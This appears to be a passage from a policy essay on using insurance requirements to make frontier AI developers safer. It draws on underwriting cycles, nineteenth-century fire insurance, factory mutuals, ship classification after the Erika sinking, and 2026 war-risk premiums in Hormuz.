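He also reports that insurers that tried to "ride out" the cycle lost both money and customers. He was describing what he saw in the industry, not testing it, and it is hard to know how many disciplined insurers did well unnoticed. But his account explains why good actuaries alone don't keep prices up. He writes that insurers kept cutting liability prices in the early 1980s although they knew claims were rising fast. In his experience, insurers adjusted the prices of business policies by as much as 50% at their own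 discretion.

### How scrutiny loosens

An insurer can make its policy more attractive without lowering the price. It can drop an exclusion, weaken a safety requirement, ask fewer questions or skip an inspection. The insurer then takes on more risk for the same premium.

There are good reasons to expect this to happen before prices fall:

- Prices are easier for others to see. Feldblum writes that it took insurers about six months to analyse and file new rates, whereas an underwriter can accept a half-completed form the same afternoon. Mildenhall notes that insurers now report price changes to regulators, rating agencies and investors. Few of these people would notice if the underwriters stopped asking for test results.
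- A price cut reduces the insurer's income at once, but skipping an inspection saves it money. Any extra claims come later.
- Customers often dislike inspections. A developer may also worry about giving an insurer access to an unreleased model, or about creating a record that someone could use against it in court.

The evidence for this order is thin. Big I, an American association of insurance agents, says that insurers in soft markets are more willing to offer cover on less information, so a high-risk applicant can more easily get away with an incomplete application. It adds that insurers that insist on full information might lose more business than they win. This is a trade body's observation, and it doesn't establish whether insurers drop questions before or after they cut prices. When insurance is a safety requirement, the order matters less than whether insurers drop the questions at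 all.

Competition also discourages insurers from paying to make a customer safer, as the sceptics Abraham and Schwarcz argue. Suppose an insurer spends $30m on testing and engineering help for a developer, which cuts the developer's expected claims from $100m a year to $80m. The work would pay for itself in 18 months if the insurer kept the customer at the original price. But after the first year, a rival can offer to cover the developer for $80m. The first insurer then has to match that price or lose the customer, and either way it doesn't recover the remaining $10m, so it may not pay for the work at all.

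This happens only if the rival can tell that the developer has become safer. If it can't, it will still charge $100m, and the first insurer can keep the customer by charging a little less. A public certificate such as AIUC-1 helps buyers prove that they are careful, but it also helps other insurers win their business. An insurer can avoid the problem by charging for the safety work separately or by selling a policy that lasts several years. The developer then has to agree to pay up front or to stay with the insurer, and both are harder to ask for when other insurers want its business.

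### Whether the cycle is predictable

To test for a cycle, economists commonly ask whether the industry's underwriting results in one year depend on its results in the two years before. The standard equation, a second-order autoregressive model, is:

qₜ = a + φ₁qₜ₋₁ + φ₂qₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Here qₜ is a measure of underwriting results in year t, such as the loss ratio, a is a constant, and εₜ is a random shock. The coefficients φ₁ and φ₂ measure how strongly last year's result and the result from two years ago carry over. Provided the series is stable, so that shocks fade, it has a cycle if φ₁² + 4φ₂ < 0. The length of the cycle in years is:

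τ = 2π / arccos(φ₁ / (2√−φ₂))

*Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?* (Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden, 2012) reproduces a well-known estimate by Cummins and Outreville from 23 years of American data, with autoregressive coefficients φ₁ = 0.90 and φ₂ = −0.77. These values imply a cycle because φ₁² + 4φ₂ = 0.81 − 3.08 = −2.27, which is negative. The cycle's length is 2π / arccos(φ₁ / (2√−φ₂)) = 2π / arccos(0.90 / 1.755) = 2π / 1.032, or about 6.1 years.

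In this model, a single shock makes the loss ratio swing above and below its average. The swings shrink over time, but new shocks start new ones. A shock that raises the ratio by 10 points leaves it 9 points above average after one year and 0.4 points above after two. The ratio is 6.6 points below average after three years, 6.2 points below after four, and 4.3 points above after six.

Delays within insurance companies are one possible cause. According to Feldblum, actuaries could be setting prices using accidents three or more years older than the period those prices applied to, so insurers might keep raising prices after claims had stopped rising. He rejects this as the main explanation because it assumes that actuaries never learn. Capital shocks don't readily explain the pattern either. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu point out that shocks should be unpredictable, and that the best-known model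 of them implies that each year depends only on the one before, unless policies overlap.

Boyer and colleagues argue that there may be no cycle to explain. They show that if φ₁ and φ₂ were chosen at random from all the values that keep the series stable, two-thirds of the pairs would count as a cycle. With a third lagged year, the figure is 93%. Across four earlier studies, they counted cycles in 80 of 134 series, or 60%, slightly less than two-thirds. The comparison is rough, since there is no particular reason to expect every pair to be equally likely in real markets, but it shows that satisfying the formula is weak evidence of a cycle.

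The estimated cycle length is also unreliable. With American data from 1967 to 2004, one version of the model gave 8.6 years and another gave 10.9. Those 38 years contain fewer than four cycles of 10.9 years.

Their forecasting test is more persuasive. They used eight methods of estimating cycles to predict changes in underwriting results from 1981 onwards, and compared them with a simple forecast from past results. The best method had a typical error of 4.32 points one year ahead, against 4.42 for the simple forecast, and none of the eight did significantly better. In simulations, the same methods usually detected cycles that were large. The authors therefore conclude that real cycles are either absent or fairly small, but concede that tests on so little data can't settle much.

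Mildenhall agrees that the traditional, predictable cycle never existed, but accepts that prices and capacity swing. He fits the same kind of model to American premiums as a share of national income since 1931, and it matches the past well but, in his words, "predicts nothing". Insurers have been slower to give up the idea of a predictable cycle. *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids*, in which Boyer makes the same case, quotes a 2007 survey in which underwriters at Lloyd's ranked managing the cycle as their industry's biggest challenge for the third year running.

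Both sides may be right, because an underwriter can face real swings without being able to predict them. Boyer and colleagues tested forecasts made only from past results, so an underwriter might still know from a customer's file that today's price is too low. The case against an insurance requirement holds if a soft market lasts long enough for developers to release dangerous models, whether or not the market follows a regular cycle.

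The timing of soft markets is unpredictable, which makes the insurance requirement harder to design. Leader's Edge reports that the next hard market began six years after the one that ended in 1978, but 13 years after the one that ended in 1987. A developer could release many generations of models in 13 years. Because regulators couldn't plan extra inspections around soft markets, any safeguards would have to be in place all the time.

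### The $100bn release at half price

In the worked example, the developer skipped $150m of safety work once competition halved the premium. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the discount.

| Price as a share of expected payout | Saved on premium | Saved on own expected loss | Total saved | Spends $150m on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150m | $50m | $200m | Yes |
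| 80% | $120m | $50m | $170m | Yes |
| 67% | $100m | $50m | $150m | Could go either way |
| 50% | $75m | $50m | $125m | No |

The turning point for the safety work is a discount of one-third. In the earlier example, the winner's curse brings the price down to only 80% of the expected loss with five bidders, and no number of bidders can bring it below 70%. But insurers may disagree much more about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If their estimates ran from 50% to 150% of the expected loss, the lowest of five would average 67% and the lowest of six would average 64%. Honest mistakes could then stop the safety work even if no insurer deliberately cut its price.

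Skipping the inspection is worse than halving the price, because the premium then stays the same whether or not the developer does the work, and the developer saves only $50m by doing it. Two smaller lapses can also add up. Suppose the insurer charges 80% of the expected payout and, after a hasty inspection, credits the developer with only 80% of the improvement. The premium falls by $96m, the total saving is $146m, and the developer skips the work. An official who looked at only one of the two 80% figures might see little to worry about.

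### What soft markets do well

An insurer that sells a $30bn policy at half price still promises victims $30bn. As long as it can pay, the developer's discount doesn't leave people harmed by an accident worse off, although it may make the accident more likely. Cheap cover also lets people do useful things that they couldn't otherwise afford to insure, and competition makes it harder for insurers to overcharge them.

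The market for AI cover lacks new insurers and capital. Some of the first insurers to offer developers large policies will probably get the price wrong, but requirements strict enough to prevent every mistake could leave no insurer willing to try. Mildenhall quotes Ed Noonan of the insurer Validus, who complained in 2015 that because of regulation at Lloyd's it had "just gotten too hard to create new products".

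Feldblum concludes that underwriting cycles are an unwelcome side effect of beneficial competition and that most proposals to smooth them would do more harm than good. This view is reasonable for ordinary business insurance, where a price war mainly hurts insurers and the customers who later face higher prices. It is less reassuring when the government relies on premiums to make a dangerous activity safer, because the people who bear the extra risk may never have bought a policy.

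### When a requirement becomes a ban

A hard market can make an insurance requirement fail in the opposite way. Mildenhall distinguishes two reasons why prices rise. Insurers may learn that a risk is more expensive than they thought, in which case customers pay more because their cover is worth more. Or insurers may have lost capital and can't sell as much cover as before, although the risk may not have changed.

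Insurers can lose this capital for reasons unrelated to AI. A model by Froot and Stein, which Harrington, Niehaus and Yu describe, implies that a loss in one line of insurance can affect prices in the others. Suppose hurricane claims use up so much capital that insurers can offer a developer only $20bn of cover when the law requires $30bn. No developer could then release a model, even a developer that had just halved its chance of causing a disaster. The requirement would give developers no reason to do safety work, because that work would no longer help them get permission.

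The timing of this pause in releases would depend on insurers' finances, although some people would welcome a pause for any reason. Developers would have good reason to rush releases while cover was still cheap and underwriters were asking few questions. Lawmakers would also face pressure to reduce the required amount of cover or suspend the rule.

A serious AI accident could cause the same shortage. Mildenhall thinks that even a moderately large loss can start a hard market if it changes how insurers see a risk. An AI accident might change their view and use up their capital at the same time. Regulators would then find it harder to judge how much of the price rise reflected real danger, while developers were asking them to waive the insurance requirement.

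## Fire insurance: price wars, price agreements and factory mutuals

American fire insurers suffered shocks like this several times in the nineteenth century, when a single fire could destroy much of a city. In 1835 a fire in New York's business district bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers. The historian Dalit Baranoff explains in *Fire Insurance in the United States* (2008) that insurers then learned to spread their policies across many cities by selling through local agents. This made one fire less likely to ruin an insurer, but by the 1860s insurers from all over the country were competing in hundreds of towns.

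### Cheap policies before the Chicago fire

Starting a fire insurer was easy. Some states required only $100,000 of capital, and most of the 38 out-of-state insurers that New York had admitted by 1855 were less than five years old. According to Baranoff, competition forced insurers to base their prices on short-term costs, which left out the fires that might destroy a city centre once or twice in a generation.

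Suppose ordinary fires cost an insurer 50 cents a year for every $100 of property it covers, and each year there is a 2% chance of a large fire that destroys 30% of that property. The large fire adds an average of 60 cents a year, so the insurer must charge at least $1.10 to cover its claims. But an insurer that charges 70 cents will make money in every year without a large fire, and will take customers from anyone charging $1.10.

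In 1866, 75 insurers formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters to agree on prices. By 1870 its members had given up and were competing on price again. In October 1871 the Great Chicago Fire burned about 18,000 buildings and left 100,000 people homeless. Insured losses were between $90m and $100m. By Baranoff's count, 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business in the city went bankrupt, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what insurers owed them.

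Other accounts give somewhat different figures. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Insurance* entry reports that 58 insurers failed and that about half of the policyholders were paid. Rough Notes, an insurance trade magazine, reports that 68 insurers failed at once, 83 paid part of what they owed and 31, or about one in six, paid in full. According to *The Ruined City*, an online history of the fire, about half of the $200m in damage was insured, but insurers' failures halved the payments. On these figures, insurance paid for between a fifth and a quarter of the damage. The people left with worthless policies would all have complied with a law requiring them to carry insurance.

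A fire in Boston bankrupted another 32 insurers in November 1872. In *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, Atkinson (1900) recalls that around 1850 he asked the president of a prosperous Boston insurer, which the fire later wrecked, whether he covered cotton mills. The president said, "we will insure them to burn up at a very low rate", but that he would not insure them against fire at any rate.

The conditions that had fed the first fire still existed in Chicago when a second large fire broke out in July 1874. Insurers then cancelled all fire insurance in the city, according to The Architecture Professor's *The Chicago Fire of July 14, 1874* (2020), a history of the city's buildings. A boycott like this puts pressure on a city only if nearly every insurer joins it.

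The surviving insurers also tried again to agree on prices. By 1875 the National Board had organised more than 1,000 local boards under its control, but agents resisted because they were used to setting their own prices. The economy had been in a slump since 1873, and the second agreement collapsed like the first. New insurers were also opening, including five mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) that began covering factories in New England between 1873 and 1875.

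### How local price agreements lasted

In 1877 the National Board stopped trying to set prices centrally and left this to local boards of agents. By the mid-1880s these boards were fixing prices in cities across the country, and most of them lasted because the agents needed one another.

To limit its losses in a large fire, an insurer rarely covered more than $10,000 on any one property, or even within one city block. A large commercial building might need 20 or more insurers, each taking $1,000 or $2,000 of the risk. Agents therefore routinely passed shares of their business to one another, and an agent who undercut the agreed price might stop receiving those shares. If enough agents joined the price agreement, they could shut out those who refused. Insurers would have to share a $30bn AI policy in much the same way, so an insurer that cut its price would still need others to take most of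 the risk.

The local boards also paid for inspections that a single insurer could not afford. Before the boards existed, agents priced buildings from personal knowledge. The boards inspected property, pooled what their members knew and drew up detailed price charts. Some used schedule rating, in which an owner paid more for a defect such as a missing fire door and less after fixing it. This is close to what supporters of regulation by insurance hope for. The price agreements also avoided the problem that Abraham and Schwarcz raise, since a rival that had agreed to the same price could not take a customer by offering a lower one.

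Many customers disliked the higher prices, and Ohio banned price agreements between insurers in 1885. By 1906, 19 states had similar laws. The laws had limited effect, because insurers set up private rating bureaus that published "advisory" prices, which insurers could follow without an open agreement.

Baranoff credits the agreements with the much better outcome of the next great fires:

| Fire | Insured losses | Insurers that failed | Share of insured losses paid |
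|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1871 | $90m–$100m | 68 | About 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | More than $50m | 32 | About 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | $55m | A few, all from Maryland | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | About two-thirds of $350m | 20 suspended business, some only for a time | About 90% |

Higher prices probably helped, but the industry had also grown. Fire insurers covered about $20bn of American property by 1904, so the Baltimore fire cost them less than 0.3% of the total they had insured. The San Francisco fire cost them more than 1%, and they still paid most of what they owed.

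It is hard to say how much customers overpaid for this security. The Merritt Committee, a New York legislative inquiry, looked for profiteering in 1910 and 1911. It found that most fire insurers made only modest profits and recommended letting them continue to set prices together. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that fire insurers lost nearly $80m on underwriting between 1860 and 1907, because the San Francisco fire wiped out all their earlier gains. But low profits don't prove that prices were fair, because insurers that fix prices together can spend the extra money on commissions and offices.

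Agreed prices also rose and fell. Baranoff writes that fire insurance began to follow a regular underwriting cycle only after insurers started to cooperate. Before then, prices were too loosely related to long-term costs for a cycle to exist.

### Building codes and product tests

After 1877 the National Board put its effort into preventing fires. In 1875 its members had collected more than 90% of the country's fire premiums, so when a city became safer, most of the savings went to the insurers that had paid for the work. In 1905 the board published a model building code, which many towns adopted in whole or in part.

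After the Baltimore fire it also sent inspectors to large cities. Crawford and Goh describe a May 1906 report that covered 55 cities, cost the insurers $183,635 and recommended changes to each city's buildings and fire defences. Within 18 months of the first inspection report, 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5m on improvements. St Louis carried out 55% of its recommendations in a year. Some of these cities would surely have spent money anyway after the Baltimore fire, but the inspectors gave them a list of what to fix.

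Electricity was a newer danger that insurers knew little about. They hesitated to cover the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, which had miles of electric wiring, and hired a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it. Local insurance groups then paid him to open a laboratory, where he and two colleagues ran 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, funded mainly by the National Board. It tested electrical goods and other products, and manufacturers paid for inspections because customers trusted its label. Between 1915 and 1923 the number of labels rose from 50 million a year to 50 million a month.

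A manufacturer that pays for its own inspection has reason to want an easy one, but Underwriters Laboratories was tied to the insurers that would pay for the fires, and no single insurer could win a customer by waiving the test. A price war could therefore lower premiums without making a badly wired lamp easier to certify. Price wars need not weaken an AI safety test either, if one body runs it for the whole market and insurers can't bargain over the result.

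By one estimate from 1910, fires were destroying $500 of American property every minute, or about $263m a year. The Richmond Fed quotes Maynard Metcalf, a zoologist who complained in 1916 that private fire insurance had "removed the individual motive for fire prevention". Metcalf was describing moral hazard. Building codes are one remedy, because owners have to obey them even if insurance would pay for the whole loss. Baranoff attributes the end of the great city fires to better construction and firefighting. Insurers' codes and inspections contributed to both, though their share is hard to separate from that of city governments and engineers.

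### What antitrust law changed

States gradually took control of the price agreements. In 1909 Kansas let its insurance commissioner overrule prices, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1914. New York chose a milder approach in 1911. Insurers could still set prices together, but they had to submit them for review, charge the same for similar property and report their premiums and losses in a standard form. By the early 1920s nearly 30 states regulated fire insurance prices.

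In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that an association of insurers in the South had broken federal antitrust law by fixing prices. Within a year, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation to the states and gave insurers a limited exemption from antitrust law. The state commissioners then wrote model laws that required insurers to get prices approved before using them. Most of the industry supported these laws because they limited competition.

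The agreements weakened after 1959, when a Senate inquiry concluded that competition should be the main control on prices. Many states stopped requiring approval of prices. By the 1970s the rating bureaus' prices were officially only advisory, and each insurer could set its own.

The bureaus survived as suppliers of data and standard wording. One of the largest is the Insurance Services Office, which wrote the AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Insurers originally pooled their data partly to stop one another from charging too little. Now a new insurer can use the shared data to enter the market without claims history of its own, which increases competition.

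### The New England factory mutuals

Some mill owners in New England found a way to reduce fires without agreeing on prices with other insurers. According to *Our history*, an account by FM, the company that descends from their mutual insurers, Zachariah Allen made his textile mill in Rhode Island safer and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, so in 1835 he and other careful owners set up a mutual.

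Atkinson, who became president of the Boston factory mutual in 1878, writes that the early mutuals set their premiums at three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same mill. They returned whatever they did not need for claims and expenses. If premiums fell short, a mutual could demand more money from its members, who in Boston each signed notes promising up to five times the premium. Owners therefore had reason to care about the condition of every other member's mill and no reason to want premiums too low to cover claims.

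At first the mutuals did less to prevent fires than their reputation suggests. Atkinson writes that before 1878, company officers inspected each mill about once a year, usually just before its policy expired. They kept no tables showing which kinds of mill burned most often, and they paid little attention to automatic sprinklers.

Atkinson's company then cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that it could not bring up to standard. It began inspecting mills every quarter, and the mutuals later shared the cost of a joint inspection service. Atkinson sorted past losses into ten classes of property and found that claims had equalled more than 60% of premiums in one class and only 10% in another. The company raised prices and improved fire protection in the worst classes. As the work grew, specialist engineers took over inspections from company executives, and the mutuals opened their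 own testing laboratories in 1886, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a short scholarly history.

In 1880 Atkinson told his fellow insurers that sprinklers had to become a condition of cover, which two of them firmly opposed. Members took ten years to do a little more than half the work of installing sprinklers, and another ten to finish it. In the meantime, Atkinson's company could renew a policy on condition that the owner installed more sprinklers, and cover less of the mill until he did. One mill with such an agreement burned down six weeks before the work was due to finish. It was the largest single loss the mutuals had suffered, but Atkinson's company had taken a smaller share of the risk than usual.

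The safety equipment was expensive compared with a year's premium. Atkinson estimated that pumps, pipes and hydrants cost up to 1.5% of a mill's value and sprinklers about 1%. In 1878 the mutuals collected premiums of about 0.9% of the amount they insured, before refunds. An owner who spent 2.5% of the mill's value to halve that premium would take more than five years to recover the money. A customer who changes insurers every year can't count on a discount lasting that long, but a member of a mutual could be more confident of it because the members kept the savings.

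### Did the mutuals make mills safer or choose safe ones?

In 50 years none of the factory mutuals in Atkinson's group had to ask its members for extra money. They also paid their claims after the Chicago and Boston fires, when many ordinary insurers could not. But the mutuals covered only mills they considered good risks and stayed out of crowded city districts. In the early years they did not insure the picker rooms, where workers opened and cleaned raw cotton and fires were common.

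Selection probably explains much of the mutuals' early record, since their founders were owners who already cared about preventing fires. The founders' basic precautions may also have helped. Sprinklers and quarterly inspections can't be the reason, because the mutuals had already gone decades without asking members for more money when Atkinson began his reforms.

Selection explains the later record less well. Paper mills had much higher losses than the average member. Instead of dropping them all, the mutuals raised their premiums and pressed the owners to rebuild to a safer design. Atkinson reports that over the next ten years his company lost no more than $5,000 on any paper mill. Broken lanterns had been another major cause of fires. His staff could not find a safe lantern in any mill, so they helped a manufacturer develop one, which took five years. After that, he writes, faulty lanterns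 caused no large losses. Choosing careful owners might reduce fires in general, but it wouldn't readily explain why large losses from one cause stopped soon after the insurer dealt with it.

The mutuals' growth is also evidence that selection does not fully explain their low losses. They insured less than $200m of property in 1878 and about $1bn in 1900. If they had only picked the safest mills, they should have run short of them and seen losses rise.

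None of this evidence compares the mutuals' mills with similar mills that had other insurers. Factories everywhere were replacing oil lamps with electric light, and animal oils with mineral oils, which were less likely to ignite spontaneously. Atkinson was also describing his own achievements. It seems likely that inspection and sprinklers reduced losses considerably after 1880, but we can't tell from his evidence by how much.

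A mill owner whom the mutuals turned away could buy a policy from an ordinary insurer and keep operating. The mutuals' rules made their members safer but didn't stop anyone else from running a dangerous mill. A law that accepted AI cover from any insurer would leave the same gap.

Mill owners also had more to gain from preventing accidents than AI developers might, because the buildings that burned were their own. Atkinson thought the mutual system unsafe for crowded city districts, where an owner could not control a dangerous neighbour. A developers' mutual would have a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders only to the extent that its members had to pay compensation.

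### Competition between the mutuals, and newer building standards

The factory mutuals gradually merged, going from a peak of 42 companies to three and then to one in 1998, according to the Hagley Library, which holds their old maps of insured mills. *FM Global*, an online encyclopaedia entry on the merged company, attributes the last merger partly to competition. The three companies shared a group of inspectors but competed for customers, and they found it hard to provide engineering services at a competitive price. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that even insurers founded to prevent losses could struggle to pay for prevention when customers had cheaper alternatives.

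Insurers still develop building standards together. The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, an insurer-funded research body, runs the FORTIFIED programme for houses that can withstand storms. A study of Alabama homes after Hurricane Sally, cited by Crawford and Goh, found that FORTIFIED construction reduced the frequency of losses by at least 55% and the loss ratio by at least 51%. Like Atkinson's results, these may partly reflect the kind of owner who chooses a safer building.

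Alabama requires insurers to give a discount to coastal homeowners who meet the standard, so an insurer can't ignore the improvement as Allen's did. But a percentage discount is still worth less when competition lowers the premium.

A local building rule does not have this weakness, because residents must follow it whether or not an insurer asks. A wildfire destroyed more than 90% of Paradise, California, in 2018, and some residents who rebuilt could get cover only from the state's insurer of last resort. The town council wrote the institute's wildfire recommendations into local law. In January 2025 Mercury became the first major insurer to sell new homeowners' policies there since the fire. The rules had not yet brought back much insurance, as Mercury had issued only 50 policies, with 200 more to come, in a town that had rebuilt about 2,600 homes.

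## Marine insurance: ship classification, agreed terms and war cover

Paradise could write insurers' advice into its building rules, but a merchant ship moves between countries, and its owner can choose where to register it. Marine insurers came to rely instead on classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and grade their condition. The shipowner pays the society for inspections, yet hull insurance, which covers damage to the ship itself, normally ends if the society withdraws the ship's grade, known as its class.

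### The first ship registers

In the mid-eighteenth century, a London underwriter had to inspect a ship himself or rely on second-hand information about its condition. *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* (University of Oxford) describes how a group at Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where the Lloyd's of London insurance market began, set up a society in 1760 to inspect ships. The society's register, first published in 1764, graded each ship's hull with a letter (A, E, I, O or U) and its equipment with a number from 1 to 4, with "A1" as the highest rating.

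At first, the people who relied on the grades funded the surveyors by subscribing to the register, according to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, and shipbuilders paid nothing to have a ship listed. The surveyors therefore had little reason to overrate a bad ship, but many shipowners thought the underwriters treated good ships unfairly. In 1797 the society decided that a ship built in London could keep the top grade for 13 years, while an identical ship from another British port could keep it for only eight. Shipowners and merchants started their own register in 1799.

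The rival register listed more ships by 1801, though most ships appeared in both. The underwriters' register lost an average of £500 a year for two decades, and by 1833 the two had only 238 subscribers between them. The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition made the grades less accurate. Its evidence is mainly complaints from the time about uneven standards and poorly supervised surveyors, rather than a comparison of the grades with later shipwrecks. In 1834 the two registers merged to form Lloyd's Register, which had 721 subscribers that year and a committee of eight underwriters, eight shipowners and eight merchants.

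Lloyd's Register tried to protect its surveyors from pressure. It paid port surveyors £150 to £200 a year, when skilled city workers earned about £50. It also moved surveyors around the country and barred them from investing in ships they inspected. In 1874 it began threatening to remove overloaded ships from the register. When Lloyd's Register suspended one steamer's class in 1878, the owners sued and lost. Parliament made the loading rule law in 1890.

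A similar rule on anchor cables had worked less smoothly. Lloyd's Register began requiring cable tests in 1862, and the government made testing compulsory two years later. Less scrupulous testing firms soon appeared, and in 1871 the government changed the law and asked Lloyd's Register to do all the tests. Shipowners who only wanted to obey the law had been able to use the easiest test it accepted, rather than one that an insurer trusted. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would create the same demand for lenient insurers unless it also set standards for them.

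Underwriters elsewhere founded similar bodies. Two underwriters and a broker set up what became Bureau Veritas in Antwerp in 1828, according to IMarEST (2024), a professional institute for marine engineers. By 1888 Lloyd's Register classified 58% of the world's shipping capacity.

### When the shipowner pays the inspector

Today a shipowner pays the classification society and can move the ship to another one. Many governments also let the societies check on their behalf that ships meet international safety rules. The European Commission warned in *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) that societies were competing hard for clients and that owners were increasingly switching between them, or "class-hopping". It added that even a single society reportedly applied different standards to different clients.

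The Commission was responding to the loss of the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 km of coast. Four societies had classified the ship during its life. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, from the French commission that investigates accidents at sea, sets out what the last two found:

- In April 1997, Bureau Veritas found that corrosion had left two of the ballast tanks in an unacceptable condition.
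- In February 1998, the Italian society RINA examined the ship at its manager's request. Parts of the deck plating had lost between 18% and 68% of their thickness, and RINA refused to accept the ship without major repairs.
- In May 1998, the Erika was still sailing with Bureau Veritas's class. Port inspectors in Norway listed 11 faults but did not detain it.
- Between June and August 1998, a shipyard in Montenegro repaired the ship. RINA took over and gave it the society's highest class.
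- In November 1999, a RINA surveyor found corrosion in the ballast tanks and asked for new measurements by January 2000. The ship carried on sailing and sank on 12 December.

RINA was strict at first, so the owner did not simply find a lenient inspector. But RINA's refusal did not take the Erika out of service, because Bureau Veritas had not withdrawn its own class.

RINA's later approval is harder to defend. CPEM thought the 1998 survey's roughly 7,000 thickness measurements were too few for a ship of that size. MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000) reports that investigators concluded the Erika would not have broken up if it had been as seaworthy as classification societies had claimed 20 days earlier. RINA asked independent engineers to consider other explanations, such as bad loading, poor repairs or a collision with a floating object. The French inquiry was not meant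 to assign blame, so it can't settle whether RINA passed the ship partly to keep a customer.

Extra inspections did little to help. Oil companies inspected the Erika seven times in its last year, often for ten hours or more, but none of them examined the structure inside the ballast tanks. Inspectors usually came while the ship was handling cargo, which made the tanks hard to enter, so they repeated what the captains told them. The owners also paid for the audit of the ship's safety management and for the inspection on behalf of Malta, where the ship was registered. An AI insurer's approval could likewise add little information if the insurer relied on the developer's own test results.

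### What changed after the Erika

In February 2000 the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) announced yearly checks of ballast tanks next to heated cargo, and promised that a ship's inspection records would be passed to its new society when it changed societies. MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* reports that RINA had complained that it knew nothing about structural problems in the Erika's sister ships. By the end of March, RINA had withdrawn class from 22 ships whose owners could not or would not meet its standards, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000), so some of these ships had probably been sailing with a class they did not deserve.

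The European Commission proposed requiring the transfer of a ship's complete file. It also wanted the power to suspend a society's recognition for a year. Finally, it proposed making societies pay for damage caused by their negligence, so a negligent society would risk losing more than a customer's fee.

Under the current IACS procedure, the old society must be told within two working days that an owner intends to leave, according to *Gathering Vessel Information*, a guide from the American classification society ABS. This makes it harder to hide a ship's defects by changing societies. In *Transfer of class*, Lloyd's Register tells owners that it makes switching as "straightforward and seamless as possible". There is nothing wrong with that, and an owner may have good reasons to switch, but a society that asks for expensive repairs still risks losing the customer.

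Rules that apply to every society can limit this risk. An international treaty has required more rigorous hull surveys of large, old tankers since 1993, and of nearly all tankers since 1996. The European Commission credits these surveys with significantly reducing ship losses and pollution. Tankers also became safer in other ways during the 1990s, so the surveys may not explain the whole reduction. The Erika had passed one of these surveys the year before it sank.

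### Price discipline in London

Classification gives competing underwriters the same basic information about a ship, but it does not stop them from charging too little. London's underwriters tried to prevent this by agreeing on terms. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Joint Hull Committee (JHC)*, underwriters from Lloyd's and from insurance companies formed the Joint Hull Committee in 1910. The agreements on renewal terms for hull policies became known as the Joint Hull Understandings.

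According to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, the committee once ruled the market "with a rod of iron", admonishing and perhaps punishing underwriters who failed to raise prices. As with the fire insurers' local boards, a shipowner could not avoid an increase by changing underwriters if all of them asked for it.

The committee used to police prices but is now largely a technical body that advises underwriters on matters such as crew competence and surveys of ships' condition. An underwriter who follows this advice can still lose business to a rival that ignores it. London underwriters also could not bind insurers in other countries, so higher prices in London would always have given shipowners a reason to buy insurance abroad.

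In October 2002, the committee estimated that recent losses could cost hull insurers worldwide as much as $750m. Much of this came from a fire on an unfinished cruise ship insured for $500m, Insurance Journal (2002) reported. The committee said prices were "still considered uneconomic" after a year of increases. In Maritime London's *Hull insurance* (2020), the committee again described years of losses and too much capacity, this time to explain why London underwriters were taking corrective action. By then, Lloyd's had supervised its underwriters more closely for years, following heavy reinsurance losses in the 1980s.

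The correction helped bring competition back. According to the insurance broker Gallagher's *Hull and Machinery Insurance Market Update H1 2024* (2024), London prices were generally considered more adequate by July 2024. New sellers had entered the market, and some of the larger insurers had set ambitious growth targets. In September 2025, Schuler (2025) reported that the chair of the hull committee at the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI) saw the market returning to a "soft environment", even as ships aged and losses became more severe.

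### Recent hull figures

Hull premiums worldwide rose by 3.5% in 2024 to $9.67bn, according to IUMI (2025), and loss ratios were fairly stable. But the value of the world's ships rose by 4% to $1.54tn, so premiums fell slightly relative to ship value, from about 63.1 cents to 62.8 cents per $100. The worldwide total includes 42% growth in Russia, where sanctions forced owners to buy insurance at home, so premiums elsewhere grew more slowly than 3.5%.

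S&P Global reports that the combined ratio for marine, aviation and energy insurance at Lloyd's worsened from 99.2% to 103.5% in 2025. Extra money set aside for claims added 11.3 points, without which the ratio would have been 92.2%. The year's new business may therefore have looked profitable while insurers found that earlier business had cost more than they thought. These figures include aircraft and oil platforms, so they are only a rough guide to hull insurance.

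Large fleets can get the biggest discounts when insurers want to grow. Insurance Insider's *Mariners concerned as hull comes under further pressure at mid-year renewals* describes prices falling by 10% or more when owners invite new offers for these fleets. Frontier AI developers would also be few and large, and an insurer eager to enter the market might offer one of them unusually easy terms. These figures don't show whether hull underwriters asked for fewer surveys as prices fell, which matters more than the discount if insurance is meant to make ships safer.

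### War cover in the Strait of Hormuz

Shipowners buy separate cover against war damage, and its price can change much faster than the price of an ordinary hull policy. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. On 2 March, Iran threatened to fire on any ship that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, and traffic almost stopped.

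Some insurers sent customers cancellation notices so that they could reassess the danger and offer cover again on new terms, according to IUMI, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Ship insurers weigh war risks for critical but perilous Gulf route* (2026). The table combines prices from The Business Times' *Maritime insurance premiums surge as Iran conflict widens* and PortNews' *Hormuz war-risk rates reach 6% as cover inquiries decline* (2026).

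| Time in 2026 | War premium, as a share of the ship's value | Cost for a $100m tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 0.25% | $250,000 |
| 5 March | About 3% | $3m |
| Height of the crisis | Up to 10% | Up to $10m |
| Shortly before the July attacks | Below 2% | Less than $2m |
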